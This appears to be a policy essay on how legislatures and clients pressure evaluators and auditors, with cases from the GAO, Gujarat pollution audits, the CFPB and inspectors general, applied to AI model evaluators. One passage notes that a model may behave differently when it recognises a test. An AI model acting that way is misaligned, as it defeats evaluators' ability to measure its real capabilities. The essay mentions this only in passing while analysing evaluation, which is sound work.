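In June 2025 House Republicans proposed a much larger and more public cut to the GAO. Their bill would have given the agency $415.4 million for fiscal 2026, 48.8% less than the year before. A rider would also have stopped it from suing the president for withholding money unless both chambers gave permission. Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025) reported that Democrats called the cut retribution for the agency's findings that President Trump had illegally withheld funds.

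The majority gave a different reason in its summary, the House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 2026* (2025), where it wrote of continuing to cut spending responsibly. The figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) make a general effort to save money an unlikely explanation. The bill would have cut $396.5 million from the GAO, but its net saving, excluding the Senate's own budget, was $281.9 million, so other spending would have risen overall. The rider on lawsuits would have saved little or nothing. Committee members rejected an amendment to restore the money by 33 votes to 27, and another to delete the rider by 34 to 28.

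The plan failed in the Senate, where a committee approved its own version by 26 votes to 1. The final law, enacted in November 2025, kept the agency's funding at $811.9 million and left out the rider.

The agency still lost almost 200 people after the funding fight, according to FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures*. More than 120 took early retirement or a buyout in a first round of offers, and about 45 more had applied in a second. The acting head told Congress that the agency's information technology group had suffered most and that some investigations might start later. The agency expected to have about 450 fewer positions in fiscal 2027 than at the end of fiscal 2024, a 10% drop.

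It is hard to say how much of this the threat caused, because the frozen budget would have forced some savings anyway. But the prospect of losing half the budget in a few months gives managers good reason to encourage departures early, and gives staff who can find other work good reason to leave.

In May 2026 the House committee tried again to cut the agency's budget, with a bill that would give it $611.9 million, about 25% less (Bloomberg Government, *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill*, 2026). Senate Republicans responded in November with a draft that would give the agency the $860 million it had requested. The House bill again limited lawsuits, but the Senate draft did not (Heller, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, 2026). Congress had not settled the matter by early December.

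The agency has kept reporting illegal withholding despite the threats. In September 2026 it told Congress that Trump could not lawfully withhold more than $800 million beyond the end of the fiscal year, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*. It had published more than half a dozen findings of illegal withholding since January 2025. But it had not sued over any of them, although members of both parties had urged it to, according to a summary of Politico's reporting in Attack of the Fanboy's *Who is Eric Ueland, Trump's nominee for comptroller general?*

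The agency may fear losing its budget. It also has only an acting head, and a suit could end with a ruling that the Comptroller General cannot sue the president at all. Outsiders can't easily tell these reasons apart, and they couldn't in 2003 either.

Trump has nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office, to lead the agency for 15 years. A Senate committee approved the nomination by 8 votes to 7 on 1 December, according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*. If the full Senate confirms him, Ueland will decide whether the agency sues over the money his current office withheld.

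### Why silence is hard to detect

A simple model shows how a threat can work without a cut. Suppose that an evaluator's leaders publish a finding only if

V > p × L.

V is how much they value publishing it, p is the chance that publication leads to retaliation, and L is what they would lose. The numbers below are all invented, and V is in millions of dollars so that it can be compared with a budget.

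Suppose an evaluator that could lose L = $12 million has found a serious fault in a model from a politically popular company. Its leaders value publication at V = 4. If they think the chance of retaliation is 10%, the expected loss is 0.10 × 12 = 1.2, which is less than V, so they publish. Then the chair of the spending committee complains about the evaluator in a private meeting, and the leaders raise their estimate to 40%. The expected loss is now 4.8, which is more than V, so they withhold the finding.

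The same evaluator would still publish a routine finding worth V = 1 if it carried a 5% risk, because the expected loss is only 0.6. It would keep posting honest reports on its website. The finding it withheld is worth four times as much as the routine one, but is also much more likely to anger someone powerful.

At a 10% risk of a cut, the evaluator publishes and loses money about one time in ten, but at a 40% risk it says nothing and loses nothing. A researcher who compared the two legislatures by counting budget cuts would wrongly conclude that the more threatening one had treated its evaluator better.

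Counting findings doesn't help much either. Suppose one model in five has a serious fault, and an evaluator tests five models and reports no faults. Its leaders may be hiding something, but five models would all be free of serious faults about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Outsiders also don't know the true rate, because measuring it is the evaluator's job. When White House and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing, sources could leak the instruction to a newspaper, but there may be no instruction to leak if leaders decide on their own to stay quiet.

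In *Walker v. Cheney*, the agency had already lost in court, which lowered V, the value of going on. If its leaders had put the chance of winning an appeal at 20%, for example, V would have been about a fifth of what the records were worth to them, and a fairly weak threat could have been enough to stop them from appealing. This may be what Walker meant by a threat that "tipped" the decision.

The model leaves out some choices. Leaders can soften a report, delay it until after a vote or send it privately to the developer, all of which are even harder to detect than complete silence. They may also publish because they think giving in would invite more threats. A finding that the public cares about can lower p by making retaliation risky for politicians. Ukraine's parliament learned this when crowds defended the anti-corruption agencies, but an obscure evaluator of AI models can't rely on that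 kind of support.

### When the audited firm pays the auditor

Private evaluators have less to fear from a legislature, but their clients can retaliate by hiring someone else. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

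The two-year experiment included 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians later repeated the measurements at some plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (harmful dust and soot). The true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors chose them to keep their clients out of trouble. Under the reformed system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

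In the model's terms, a Gujarat auditor who reported honestly under the old system faced a high p and a large L, since the client could take away next year's fee. The central pool removed most of that risk, and the repeat measurements made lying riskier. Because the researchers introduced these changes together, nobody can tell how much random assignment and central payment would have achieved without the repeat measurements.

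If auditors were paid from a pool whose size a legislature set every year, they would no longer depend on the firms they audit, but they would all depend on the same politicians. A fixed levy on developers would reduce that dependence for as long as the levy stayed unchanged.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

The Gujarat result is probably the most relevant to private AI auditors, because developers choose them, give them access and often pay them. Their incentives are similar to those of the Gujarat auditors, even if they are more scrupulous. A levy on developers could pay for testing, and a public office could assign auditors at random. However, only a handful of firms can test the most capable models well, and a firm assigned to audit a developer this year may hope for consulting work from that developer next year.

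The experiments also had a fairly reliable measure of the truth, which AI evaluation mostly lacks. Technicians could take another sample from a chimney, and engineers could dig up a road. An AI model may fail a dangerous task because it can't do it, because the testers used poor prompts, or because it behaved differently when it recognised a test, so two honest teams can disagree. Repeat tests would still help, but different results would be weaker evidence of dishonesty than a false smoke reading.

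No comparable experiment on AI evaluators seems to exist. The studies from Indonesia, Brazil and India can't show whether developers make models safer because they expect a test, how often evaluators hold back findings to protect their budgets, or how many more dangerous models would reach the public if an evaluator closed. There are also far fewer leading AI developers than villages or factories, so researchers could hardly run a similar experiment by withdrawing testing from half of them at random and counting the accidents.

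Researchers could instead test the auditors by planting known faults in copies of a model, giving the copies to several testing teams and deciding by lot whether the developer or a central fund pays each team. The difference in how many of these faults the two groups reported would show how much the source of the money matters. Testing the effect of a political threat would be harder, because people who know they are in an experiment also know that nobody will really close their institute.

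## When is it legitimate to reorganise or defund an evaluator?

A legislature may be wrong to close an evaluator even when it has the legal right to do so, and it may have good reasons to close one that deserves its good reputation. Constitutional scholars have mostly debated this question for election commissions, auditors and anti-corruption agencies, and their arguments only partly apply to a body that mainly checks companies.

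### The case for legislative control

Voters can remove legislators but not testers, which matters because judging a model takes more than measurement. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model slightly raises the chance that an amateur could make a toxin, and also speeds up research on medicines. Testers can estimate both effects, but they can't determine by experiment how much risk the medicines are worth. An unelected evaluator may be making that judgement whenever it sets the threshold for calling a model dangerous.

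The US Supreme Court made a similar complaint in 2010 about the audit regulator's protection from dismissal. *Congressional Control of Agency Expertise* quotes the Court's warning that "the diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability". Voters who dislike what an insulated body does may not know whom to punish.

Bowie and Renan, in *The Separation-of-Powers Counterrevolution*, defend the right of elected politicians to decide how the parts of government fit together. They call the resulting arrangement "inherently provisional" and consider this a strength, because each generation can renegotiate it. A legislature could use this freedom to insulate a watchdog as well as to weaken one.

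Experts can also be partisan. Ackerman argues in *The New Separation of Powers* (2000) that American coalitions that create an agency try to fill it with ideological allies, who then pick like-minded successors. An AI evaluator could also come to share developers' outlook without anyone behaving corruptly, because many of the people who can test the most capable models have worked for the developers or may want to.

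Lawyers call this capture, meaning that an industry steers the agency that is supposed to check it. Insulating a captured evaluator would protect the industry's influence. Khaitan (2021) warns in *Guarantor Institutions* that a compromised watchdog may even make the conduct it should prevent look respectable. Formal independence doesn't prevent bad judgement either. The campaign group Protect Borrowers points out in *Judicial Reform, Not Agency Independence, Will Protect the Working Class* that independent regulators allowed the mortgages and risky bets behind the 2008 financial crisis.

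An evaluator can also outlive its purpose. The people who built it are unlikely to recommend closing it, and specialists tend to give their own mission more weight than anyone else would. Its funding could pay for food inspectors or nurses instead, and only a legislature compares all these uses.

AI also changes quickly. A laboratory set up to question chatbots may lack the equipment and skills to test systems that act on real computer networks. If a legislature had guaranteed that laboratory's mandate and budget for 20 years, it would have protected an institution poorly suited to testing current systems for most of that time.

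### The case for insulation

Legislators have their own interests in what a watchdog finds. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, whom Khaitan quotes, argued that the worst guardian of a rule is the institution the rule restrains, because it has the best opportunity and the strongest motive to break it. Political parties make this worse. Tushnet (2021) explains in *Why a Fourth Branch?*, a chapter of *The New Fourth Branch*, that a legislature controlled by one party will usually not investigate threats from its own party's executive, and will exaggerate threats from a rival party's executive.

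Khaitan proposes the term "guarantor institution" for a body that protects a specific constitutional commitment that powerful people want to frustrate and are able to. Most governments keep public order without such a body, because disorder threatens them too. Khaitan's model case is an independent election commission, which is needed because the party in power gains by bending election rules. The constitution has to protect the commission as well as the commitment to fair elections, because otherwise a government that can't repeal the commitment can abolish the commission.

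Ackerman wants constitutions to create an "integrity branch" against corruption, with a guaranteed minimum share of government revenue to stop politicians facing exposure from shrinking it to a few well-paid officials. Ackerman cited England's Audit Commission as one existing example. Parliament had insulated it from the councils it audited, but not from ministers, who announced its abolition ten years after Ackerman wrote.

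Defenders of insulation can also answer the argument about voters. Voters can hold politicians responsible for dangerous AI only if they know about the danger, and they learn about it partly from evaluators' findings. If a majority can suppress those findings, it escapes the judgement at the next election that was supposed to justify its control.

A rule can lapse if people break it and nobody objects. Khaitan gives the example of a convention that ministers resign after a major scandal in their department. If one minister after another refuses and nobody objects, the convention eventually no longer requires them to resign. Something similar could happen to a developer's promise not to release models above a certain level of risk. An evaluator with no power to punish can still keep such a promise in force by reporting each breach.

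Ackerman and Khaitan both want some control over watchdogs. Ackerman worries about open-ended investigations and thinks a watchdog with a very broad remit becomes a tempting target for political vendettas. Khaitan wants guarantors to answer to people with a reason to keep them effective, such as opposition parties, civil society and the press.

Even then, insulation may not achieve much. Tushnet's *Conclusion* to the same book raises the possibility that these institutions work best in countries with stable, competing parties, which need them least. Ackerman's two success stories, the anti-corruption agencies of Hong Kong and Singapore, also complicate the case for insulation, because both reported directly to an autocratic leader who happened to want corruption stopped.

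### Does an AI evaluator belong among the guarantors?

No current AI evaluator qualifies as a guarantor under Khaitan's definition, which requires constitutional protection for both the institution and the commitment it serves. CAISI and UK AISI aren't even established by statute. Most of their work resembles that of a product safety agency. Elected politicians often change food and car safety rules, and few people think every such change endangers democracy.

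Protecting too much of government from elected politicians is also a problem, because elections then decide rather little. In *We Need a Fourth Branch*, Rangappa would place even the US Treasury and the Justice Department in a protected fourth branch.

But a legislature sometimes has reason to side with a developer against an AI evaluator. The governing party may have promised voters an AI boom, taken donations from the developer or bought its models for the army. If a ministry uses a model to decide who gets benefits, a report that the model is unreliable also reflects badly on the ministry. Some AI evaluations therefore involve the same conflict of interest that justifies an election commission, while others involve almost none.

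Another argument for insulation doesn't depend on constitutional commitments. Barkow (2010) argues in *Insulating Agencies* that independent agencies are often meant to withstand one-sided pressure from industry, and that protecting their leaders from presidential dismissal may not be enough. In Barkow's consumer protection examples, as in AI evaluation, a few firms care intensely about a decision and millions of people care a little.

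A review of Barkow's article in Jotwell, an online law journal, contrasts the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which was notoriously ineffective despite having the classic protections, with the newer Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had several more. The comparison is weaker now, because the extra protections did not prevent the 2025 cut to the bureau's funding, which left its powers and duties unchanged, as AIER's *Appropriations, Ambition, and the Madisonian Constitution* notes. Bagley (2010), in *Agency Hygiene*, a reply to Barkow, observes that a diligent agency may be overwhelmed because the firms it regulates have pressed legislators to cut its funds.

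The two cases conflict less if political choices are separated from test results. How much risk a country accepts, how much it spends on testing and which ministry does the testing are political choices, and a new majority may fairly change them. Whether a particular model failed a particular test is a question of fact, and no minister or committee chair should be able to alter or bury the answer. The hard cases arise when a legislature uses those political choices to control test results.

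### Signs of reform and signs of nullification

Legislators who want to improve an evaluator may vote for the same bill as those who want to silence it, and both will call it reform. Outsiders can't observe motives directly, but they can look at when the change is made, what reasons are published, whether the work continues, how the people in office are treated, how independent the successor body is, and whether the change has support across parties.

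Timing attracts the most attention, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose an evaluator publishes k unwelcome findings a year, at random moments. The chance that an innocent reorganisation comes within three months after one of them is

1 − e^(−k/4).

If an evaluator publishes four such findings a year, a reform unrelated to them still has a 63% chance of coming within three months of one, so the timing is weak evidence of revenge. If it publishes one every two years, the chance is only 12%. Suppose that a vengeful legislature would act within three months 90% of the time, and that an observer starts out thinking revenge and reform equally likely. After seeing the short gap, the observer should put the chance of revenge at about 59% for the first evaluator and 88% for the second. These numbers are invented, but they show that a short gap is much stronger evidence of revenge when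 the evaluator rarely publishes such findings. A draft of the plan that predates the finding is good evidence for reform, provided that it already contained the harmful provision.

Published reasons are useful when they are specific enough to check. If a legislature says it is cutting an evaluator to save money, other budgets in the same bill should be falling too. That was not true of the 2025 House bill that would have halved the GAO's budget. If the legislature says the evaluator is biased, one would expect an outside review of the evaluator's tests before it is abolished.

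To check continuity, someone should list the evaluator's tasks before the change and find out who does each one afterwards, with what staff and money. The list has to include publication and access to unreleased models, because a successor can keep the testing and quietly drop both. Several major releases might occur during a six-month gap between the old body and the new one.

As in the European court cases, letting the director finish the term or move to an equivalent post is a good sign. The number of senior jobs that become political appointments also matters. Berry and Gersen found in *Agency Design and Political Control* that the extent of such appointments affects how responsive American agencies are to politics when they distribute federal money. Handing out grants is quite different from testing models, but in both cases the leaders owe their jobs to politicians.

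The successor's independence is best compared with the old body's rather than with an ideal. Moving an evaluator from one minister to another may not change its formal independence if either minister could dismiss its head, but the new minister may have a stronger stake in the results.

Khaitan thinks a guarantor is likely to be legitimate only if at least some of the parties that lost the election trust it. Opposition votes for a reorganisation are therefore a good sign, though not a reliable one. An opposition may reject a sensible reform just to deny the government a success, and rival parties may join forces against a watchdog that has embarrassed them all. Developers can also donate to both sides.

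### An invented case

Suppose a commerce ministry has an AI evaluator with 100 staff and a budget of $40 million a year. In March the evaluator reports that a simple attack defeats the safeguards of a model from the country's largest developer. This is the evaluator's most embarrassing published finding in two years. In May the government introduces a bill to move the evaluator to the security ministry, double its budget to $80 million and keep all its results secret.

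A public review recommended the move the previous summer because the testers needed classified intelligence about attackers, but it did not suggest ending publication. The director will serve the remaining two years of a five-year term. Of the 100 staff, 85 will transfer and 15 will not, because they can't get security clearance. The bill passes the 100-seat legislature with 60 votes, from all 52 government members and 8 of the 48 opposition members.

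| Sign | Evidence for reform | Evidence for nullification |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The plan to move is older than the finding | The secrecy clause appeared two months after it |
| Published reasons | Testers need intelligence, and details could help attackers | Neither reason requires hiding every result |
| Continuity | Twice the money for testing | No information for the public |
| People in office | Director finishes the term, most staff move | 15 testers leave |
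| Successor's independence | Formal protection is no weaker than before | The security ministry buys models from the same developer |
| Support across parties | 8 opposition votes | 40 opposition members voted against or stayed away |

The larger budget can't make up for the secrecy, because the two affect different kinds of oversight. With more money and better intelligence, the evaluator might find more faults and persuade developers to fix them. That could strengthen the government's check on developers, but the public's check on the government would become much weaker. If the ministry ignored a serious warning because it needed the model, nobody outside would know. Someone might reasonably support the bill because they care mainly about preventing an attack next year, or oppose it because they worry more about governments hiding their mistakes.

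No one can identify a single motive for the bill either. Suppose that 25 of its 60 supporters were sincerely concerned about security and wanted better intelligence for the testers, 15 wanted the jobs that the larger evaluator would bring to their districts, 10 were angry about the March report and wanted revenge, and 10 followed their party leaders. The bill needed 51 votes, so it could not have passed without the angry members, but it also needed each of the other three groups.

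In real cases outsiders don't have these figures. Bagley describes the same difficulty in proving capture at the American pipeline safety agency. Pipeline accidents had killed 60 people in five years, and industry influence was one possible explanation. But the agency might instead have lacked legal powers, money or competent staff, or the country might have been tolerating some explosions because preventing them all would cost too much. To prove capture, an investigator would have to show that the agency would have done its job more zealously without industry pressure. Similarly, an investigator who suspects retaliation would have to show that the legislature would have left the evaluator alone if not for the finding.

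Proposing an amendment can sometimes reveal more about a government's motives than arguing about them. In the invented case, an opponent could accept the move and the money but propose that the evaluator publish a one-page result for every model, without technical details, and give the full report to a cross-party committee with security clearance. This would address both of the government's stated reasons. A government that cared only about security would have little cause to refuse. If it did refuse, it might still have an honest reason, such as a fear that even a short result would tell attackers which model to target, but it would have to state and defend that reason.

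## Which safeguards protect evaluators and auditors, and do they work?

Public auditors, human rights commissions and budget watchdogs faced hostile governments long before AI evaluators existed. Each has an international standard on how the law should protect it. None of these standards binds a legislature, but together they cover most of the ways politicians can weaken an evaluator.

### Three international standards

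The standard for public auditors is INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), which the worldwide association of supreme audit institutions (SAIs) first endorsed in 2007. It has eight principles:

1. an effective legal framework that governments apply in practice
2. independent heads with secure tenure and legal immunity for their official work
3. a broad mandate and full discretion in carrying it out
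4. unrestricted access to information
5. the right and duty to report
6. freedom to decide the content and timing of reports, and to publish them
7. effective follow-up of recommendations
8. control over their own management, with enough staff and money

INTOSAI's declaration mainly protects auditors from the executive, which should neither control an auditor's resources nor be able to remove its head. It makes the legislature responsible for ensuring that auditors have enough money, and auditors who run short may appeal to the legislature directly. The legislature may not interfere in the choice or conduct of audits, but if it cuts an auditor's funding itself, the auditor has nobody left to appeal to. INTOSAI also concedes that no audit institution meets all of the declaration's detailed provisions.

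Human rights institutions have the Paris Principles, which came out of a UN-sponsored meeting in 1991. The version in the UN General Assembly's *Principles relating to the status of national institutions* (1993), annexed to a resolution, says that an institution should have "as broad a mandate as possible", written into the constitution or a statute. Its members should have fixed terms, and its funding should cover its own staff and premises. A network of human rights institutions enforces the principles to some extent by grading its members, and only those with an "A" may speak at the UN Human Rights Council.

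The OECD's *Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions* apply to bodies such as Hungary's former Fiscal Council, which analyse budgets but cannot compel anyone. This lack of power makes these bodies the closest match for today's AI evaluators. The 22 principles include fixing leaders' terms in law, preferably for longer than the electoral cycle, and allowing dismissal only for cause. Release dates for major reports should be set in advance, which makes it harder for a minister to delay one until after a vote. The OECD also recommends regular outside reviews of each institution's work. An evaluator with a recent favourable review would be better able to answer a politician who calls it biased.

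### Protecting the institution and its leaders

**Constitutional status** prevents repeal by an ordinary majority. Mexico's transparency institute had this protection, but the Senate still stalled its work by leaving seats empty, and a larger majority later amended the constitution to close the institute. Constitutions are also poorly suited to technical detail, so an evaluator with constitutional status would still depend on ordinary laws for most of its powers.

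**Fixed, staggered terms** slow a takeover of an evaluator's board. If a board has n seats and terms of T years that end at even intervals, one seat opens every T/n years. On a five-member board with ten-year terms, a new government would wait four to six years for the three vacancies that give it a majority. With five-year terms, it would wait two to three years. Resignations shorten the wait, and a legislature can avoid it by adding seats or abolishing the board.

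A government can also replace an evaluator's head by refusing to reappoint them. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, found that this was the most common way European governments replaced the heads of regulators for political reasons. In one of their examples, Portugal did not reappoint Abel Mateus, the chairman of its competition authority, after he argued with ministers over his tough treatment of former state-owned utilities. A single, longer term removes the temptation to please ministers to win reappointment, although an evaluator's head might then try to please a future employer in the industry.

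In its comments on a bill for Northern Ireland's fiscal council, the OECD (2025) noted that many countries require a second body, such as a parliamentary committee, to approve appointments. This makes it harder to appoint someone for their political loyalty, but it also gives opponents another chance to block a good candidate. The OECD's suggestion to appoint successors before terms end would help prevent vacancies, as would a rule that members stay until someone replaces them.

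**For-cause protection** blocks dismissals over unwelcome findings. In the United States, *Trump v. Slaughter* made it unavailable for most evaluators with power over developers. Elsewhere, a government can get round it by alleging misconduct or abolishing the office. **Advance notice of dismissals** is meant to prevent sudden removals and give legislators time to object. It is weaker than for-cause protection because the government may dismiss anyone as long as it first tells the legislature why.

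### Protecting the money

**Multi-year funding** gives opponents fewer chances to defund an evaluator. If they have a 10% chance of blocking its money at each vote, the chance that they succeed at least once in five annual votes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With a single five-year appropriation, the chance is 10%, unless the legislature later passes a law to take the money back. But a fixed sum buys fewer evaluations as testing gets more expensive.

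**A levy on developers** can grow with the industry and needs no yearly vote, but the legislature can still lower the rate or cap what the evaluator may spend. The US Securities and Exchange Commission collects fees that offset its budget, but Congress decides every year how much it may spend.

**Sending the budget directly to the legislature** stops a finance ministry from cutting it first, but doesn't stop the legislature from cutting it. American inspectors general, who audit federal departments from inside, have a weaker form of this protection. The president may propose less than they asked for, but the published budget has to show their original request, so Congress can see the difference.

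### Protecting access and publication

**A right of access** prevents a government or developer from withholding information from an evaluator. They usually get around it by delaying. A developer that hands over a model two days before release has arguably complied, but the testers can't do much in that time. The right therefore needs deadlines and a penalty, and the OECD adds that the law should list any exceptions.

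**A duty to publish** makes it harder to suppress findings quietly. It also protects an evaluator's leaders, because a committee chair has less reason to threaten a director who has no choice about publishing. Officials can still classify the results, or comply with a one-page summary that leaves out the bad news, so the law has to specify what the report must contain.

**Several evaluators with overlapping tasks** make it harder to suppress a finding by closing one body. If a hostile government has a 30% chance of silencing each of three evaluators, and the chances are independent, it has a 2.7% chance (0.3³) of silencing all three. If one spending bill funds all three, a single vote could silence them together, and the chance stays close to 30%. Overlap protects best when the evaluators have different funders or work in different countries. But overlap also lets opponents argue that the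 evaluators duplicate each other's work, an argument that helped to close the US Office of Technology Assessment.

### Do legal protections work in practice?

Hanretty and Koop tried to measure whether bodies with stronger legal protection are freer from political pressure. They couldn't observe private pressure from ministers directly, so they used two substitute measures from research on central banks. Turnover is one divided by the average number of years that a chief executive stays. Vulnerability is the share of changes of government that are followed within six months by a new chief executive. They calculated both for 87 regulators in 17 West European countries, using the careers of 321 chief executives.

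Regulators with stronger legal protection were somewhat more independent in practice, after allowing for differences between countries. A rise of one standard deviation in legal protection went with a rise of about a quarter of a standard deviation in actual independence. An improvement of one standard deviation in the rule of law, about the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, went with a rise more than twice as large. Regulators were also more independent where a government needed the agreement of more parties or chambers to act against them.

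Greece's financial markets regulator, whose entire board the government replaced after the 2004 election, illustrates the size of these effects. According to the study, making it as independent as its German counterpart would require Greece to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give the regulator almost the strongest legal protection in the sample. Even the modest effect of legal protection is a little fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant when replacements were counted within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six.

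CAISI would do badly on the first measure. It has had at least four heads in about three years, counting the acting director. That is a turnover of roughly 1.3 a year, compared with an average of 0.19 and a high of 0.73 among the European regulators. Three years is a short period and not every departure was political, but few European regulators probably had such an unsettled start.

Research on central banks suggests something similar. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) compared 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. In industrial countries, central banks with more legal independence tended to have lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence made no clear difference, but countries that frequently replaced their central bank governors tended to have higher inflation. Legal protections therefore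 seem to work best where politicians already tend to follow the law.

Studies of human rights institutions are more encouraging. Linos and Pegram's *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (2017) found that formal safeguards contributed greatly to effectiveness, even under authoritarian governments. The power to handle complaints was especially useful, because an institution that has helped many people has more supporters when a government attacks it. An AI evaluator that tests models for a few officials has no such supporters, but it might gain some by taking reports from users, hospitals or schools about models that behave dangerously.

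The wording of a safeguard matters too. Linos and Pegram (2016) compared 22 safeguards in 107 countries with the text of the Paris Principles, which words some terms firmly and others flexibly. For example, an institution may handle complaints but doesn't have to. Democracies and authoritarian states both followed the firmly worded terms closely. Where the wording was flexible, authoritarian states ignored the task or did less of it, so a flexible clause seemed to achieve no more than leaving the task out. This counts against the usual legislative compromise of changing "shall publish" to "may publish, as appropriate".

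### What auditors report about interference

The INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI), which supports public auditors, asks them every three years how independent they are. IDI's *Global SAI Stocktaking Report 2023* (2023), which covers 166 audit institutions, found that their average independence score was 73 out of 100 and had fallen for the third survey in a row. That survey was still the latest when the OECD and IDI published a joint study in May 2026.

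| Protection or problem | Share of audit institutions |
|---|---|
| Law protects the head's tenure and limits dismissal | 80% |
| Full freedom to publish | 66% |
| Full access to information | 46% |
| Executive interference in the budget process | 44% |
| Right to appeal to a top court against interference | 43% |
| Budget goes directly to the legislature | 20% |

Most countries protect the head of the audit institution from dismissal, but few keep the finance ministry out of its budget. Governments can therefore fairly easily use the budget to put pressure on an auditor they can't dismiss. The share of audit reports that were published fell from 77% in the 2020 survey to 69%. Access to information has declined more sharply since 2017, when 70% of institutions reported full access, according to OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026).

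Only 10% of the auditors reported undue interference with the head's own work. These are their own answers, and some heads may have been too nervous to report it.

The joint study argues that legal safeguards are not enough. Of the main factors that audit institutions said strengthened their independence, 58% were informal, such as trust and good working relationships. A good reputation makes an attack riskier for politicians, and OECD/IDI observe that governments often attack a watchdog's credibility before they attack its independence. However, a reputation takes years to build and is harder to secure by law than a fixed term.

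### Does the law cause the independence?

A link between strong laws and independent watchdogs doesn't show that the laws caused the independence. A government that already intends to leave a regulator alone loses little by writing protections into law. Its restraint would then explain both the protections and the regulator's independence, and copying the law in a country with a less tolerant government would achieve less than the studies suggest.

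The bias can also run the other way. The least trusted governments have the most reason to promise strong protection, for example to reassure foreign investors. There is a hint of this in Hanretty and Koop's data. The simple correlation between legal and actual independence was close to zero (0.03), and the effect of the law appeared only after they controlled for the rule of law and other differences. Some countries with weak courts may have passed strong statutes as a substitute.

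An institution's performance can also affect its independence. Cukierman and colleagues found that inflation and the turnover of central bank governors each affected the other. Frequent dismissals may weaken a bank's resistance to inflation, but high inflation also leads to dismissals. Similarly, an evaluator that misses a dangerous model might lose its director for a good reason, but a researcher who measures independence by counting departures would record this as a loss of independence.

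Better evidence would come from countries forced to change their laws by outside pressure, such as an EU directive, because their governments did not choose the timing. For now, legal protection seems to help somewhat, and its effect seems to depend heavily on whether courts and politicians enforce it. Two recent American cases show what happens when these protections come under severe strain.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

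Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010, after the financial crisis, to supervise banks and other lenders. Its designers feared that the industry would persuade appropriators to underfund it, so they gave it standing funding. Every quarter the director asks the Federal Reserve for the amount the bureau reasonably needs, and the Fed has to pay it, up to a yearly limit. The limit was 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for rising wages.

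Trade groups for payday lenders argued in court that this arrangement violated the constitutional rule that public money may be spent only under an appropriation made by law. A federal appeals court agreed in 2022, which put everything the bureau had done in doubt. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the argument by seven to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is a law that authorises spending from a particular source for particular purposes. It does not have to expire every year or name an exact sum. Early Congresses had let customs officers live on the fees they collected. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that such funding lets an agency escape Congress's most important control. Under the decision, Congress could lawfully fund an AI evaluator in the same way.

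President Trump dismissed the bureau's director, Rohit Chopra, on 1 February 2025. The Supreme Court had struck down the director's protection from dismissal in 2020. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, took over as acting head and ordered staff to stop nearly all their work. The Fed could not refuse the bureau's funding requests, but this safeguard relied on the director to make them. Vought told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter because it already had about $712 million.

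In April the new leadership tried to dismiss about 1,500 of the bureau's roughly 1,700 employees. A staff union had already won a court order against dismantling the bureau, and judges stopped the dismissals. An appeals panel sided with the administration in August. The full appeals court set that decision aside in December and heard the case again in February 2026.

Congress cut the funding limit in July 2025 as part of Trump's tax and spending law. Republicans had first tried to reduce it to zero, but the Senate's parliamentarian objected. The final law lowered it from 12% to 6.5%, or from about $823 million a year to $446 million. The law passed the House 218 to 214 and the Senate 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

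Standing funding had protected the bureau from Congress for about 14 years, including several periods when Republicans controlled at least one chamber and wanted to bring it into the yearly budget. Opponents had to pass a law to change the funding, because it would continue even if they blocked a spending bill. But reconciliation, the simple-majority procedure they eventually used, is designed for this kind of permanent spending. Standing funding is safer than an annual appropriation when Congress is deadlocked, but may be less safe when one party holds the presidency and narrow majorities in both chambers.

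The executive then tried to stop the funding by reinterpreting the law. The statute requires the Fed to pay the bureau from the Fed's "combined earnings". In November 2025 the Justice Department concluded that "combined earnings" meant profits, and that the Fed had none because its interest payments exceeded its income. The Fed had continued to fund the bureau throughout its previous years of losses. Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected the new interpretation on 30 December, and in January 2026 Vought asked the Fed for $145 million.

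In 2025 the bureau had hundreds of millions of dollars that its own leadership did not want to use, so the lower limit was not its main trouble. A law for an AI evaluator could partly address this problem by making the transfer automatic, with a fixed minimum, and by requiring a certain number of evaluations every year. Someone with standing to sue would still have to enforce the evaluation requirement.

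### The dismissed inspectors general

Congress created most of the federal inspectors general from 1978 onward. The president can dismiss Senate-confirmed inspectors general for almost any reason, but since 2008 the law has required 30 days' notice to both chambers. After Trump removed several inspectors general in 2020 with little explanation, Congress changed the law in 2022 to require that the notice give detailed, case-specific reasons.

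On 24 January 2025, four days into Trump's second term, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities", without first notifying Congress. Charles Grassley, a Republican senator who had defended inspectors general for decades, and the Democratic senator Richard Durbin asked the president for the reasons Congress had not been given. Congress took no action that could have reversed the dismissals.

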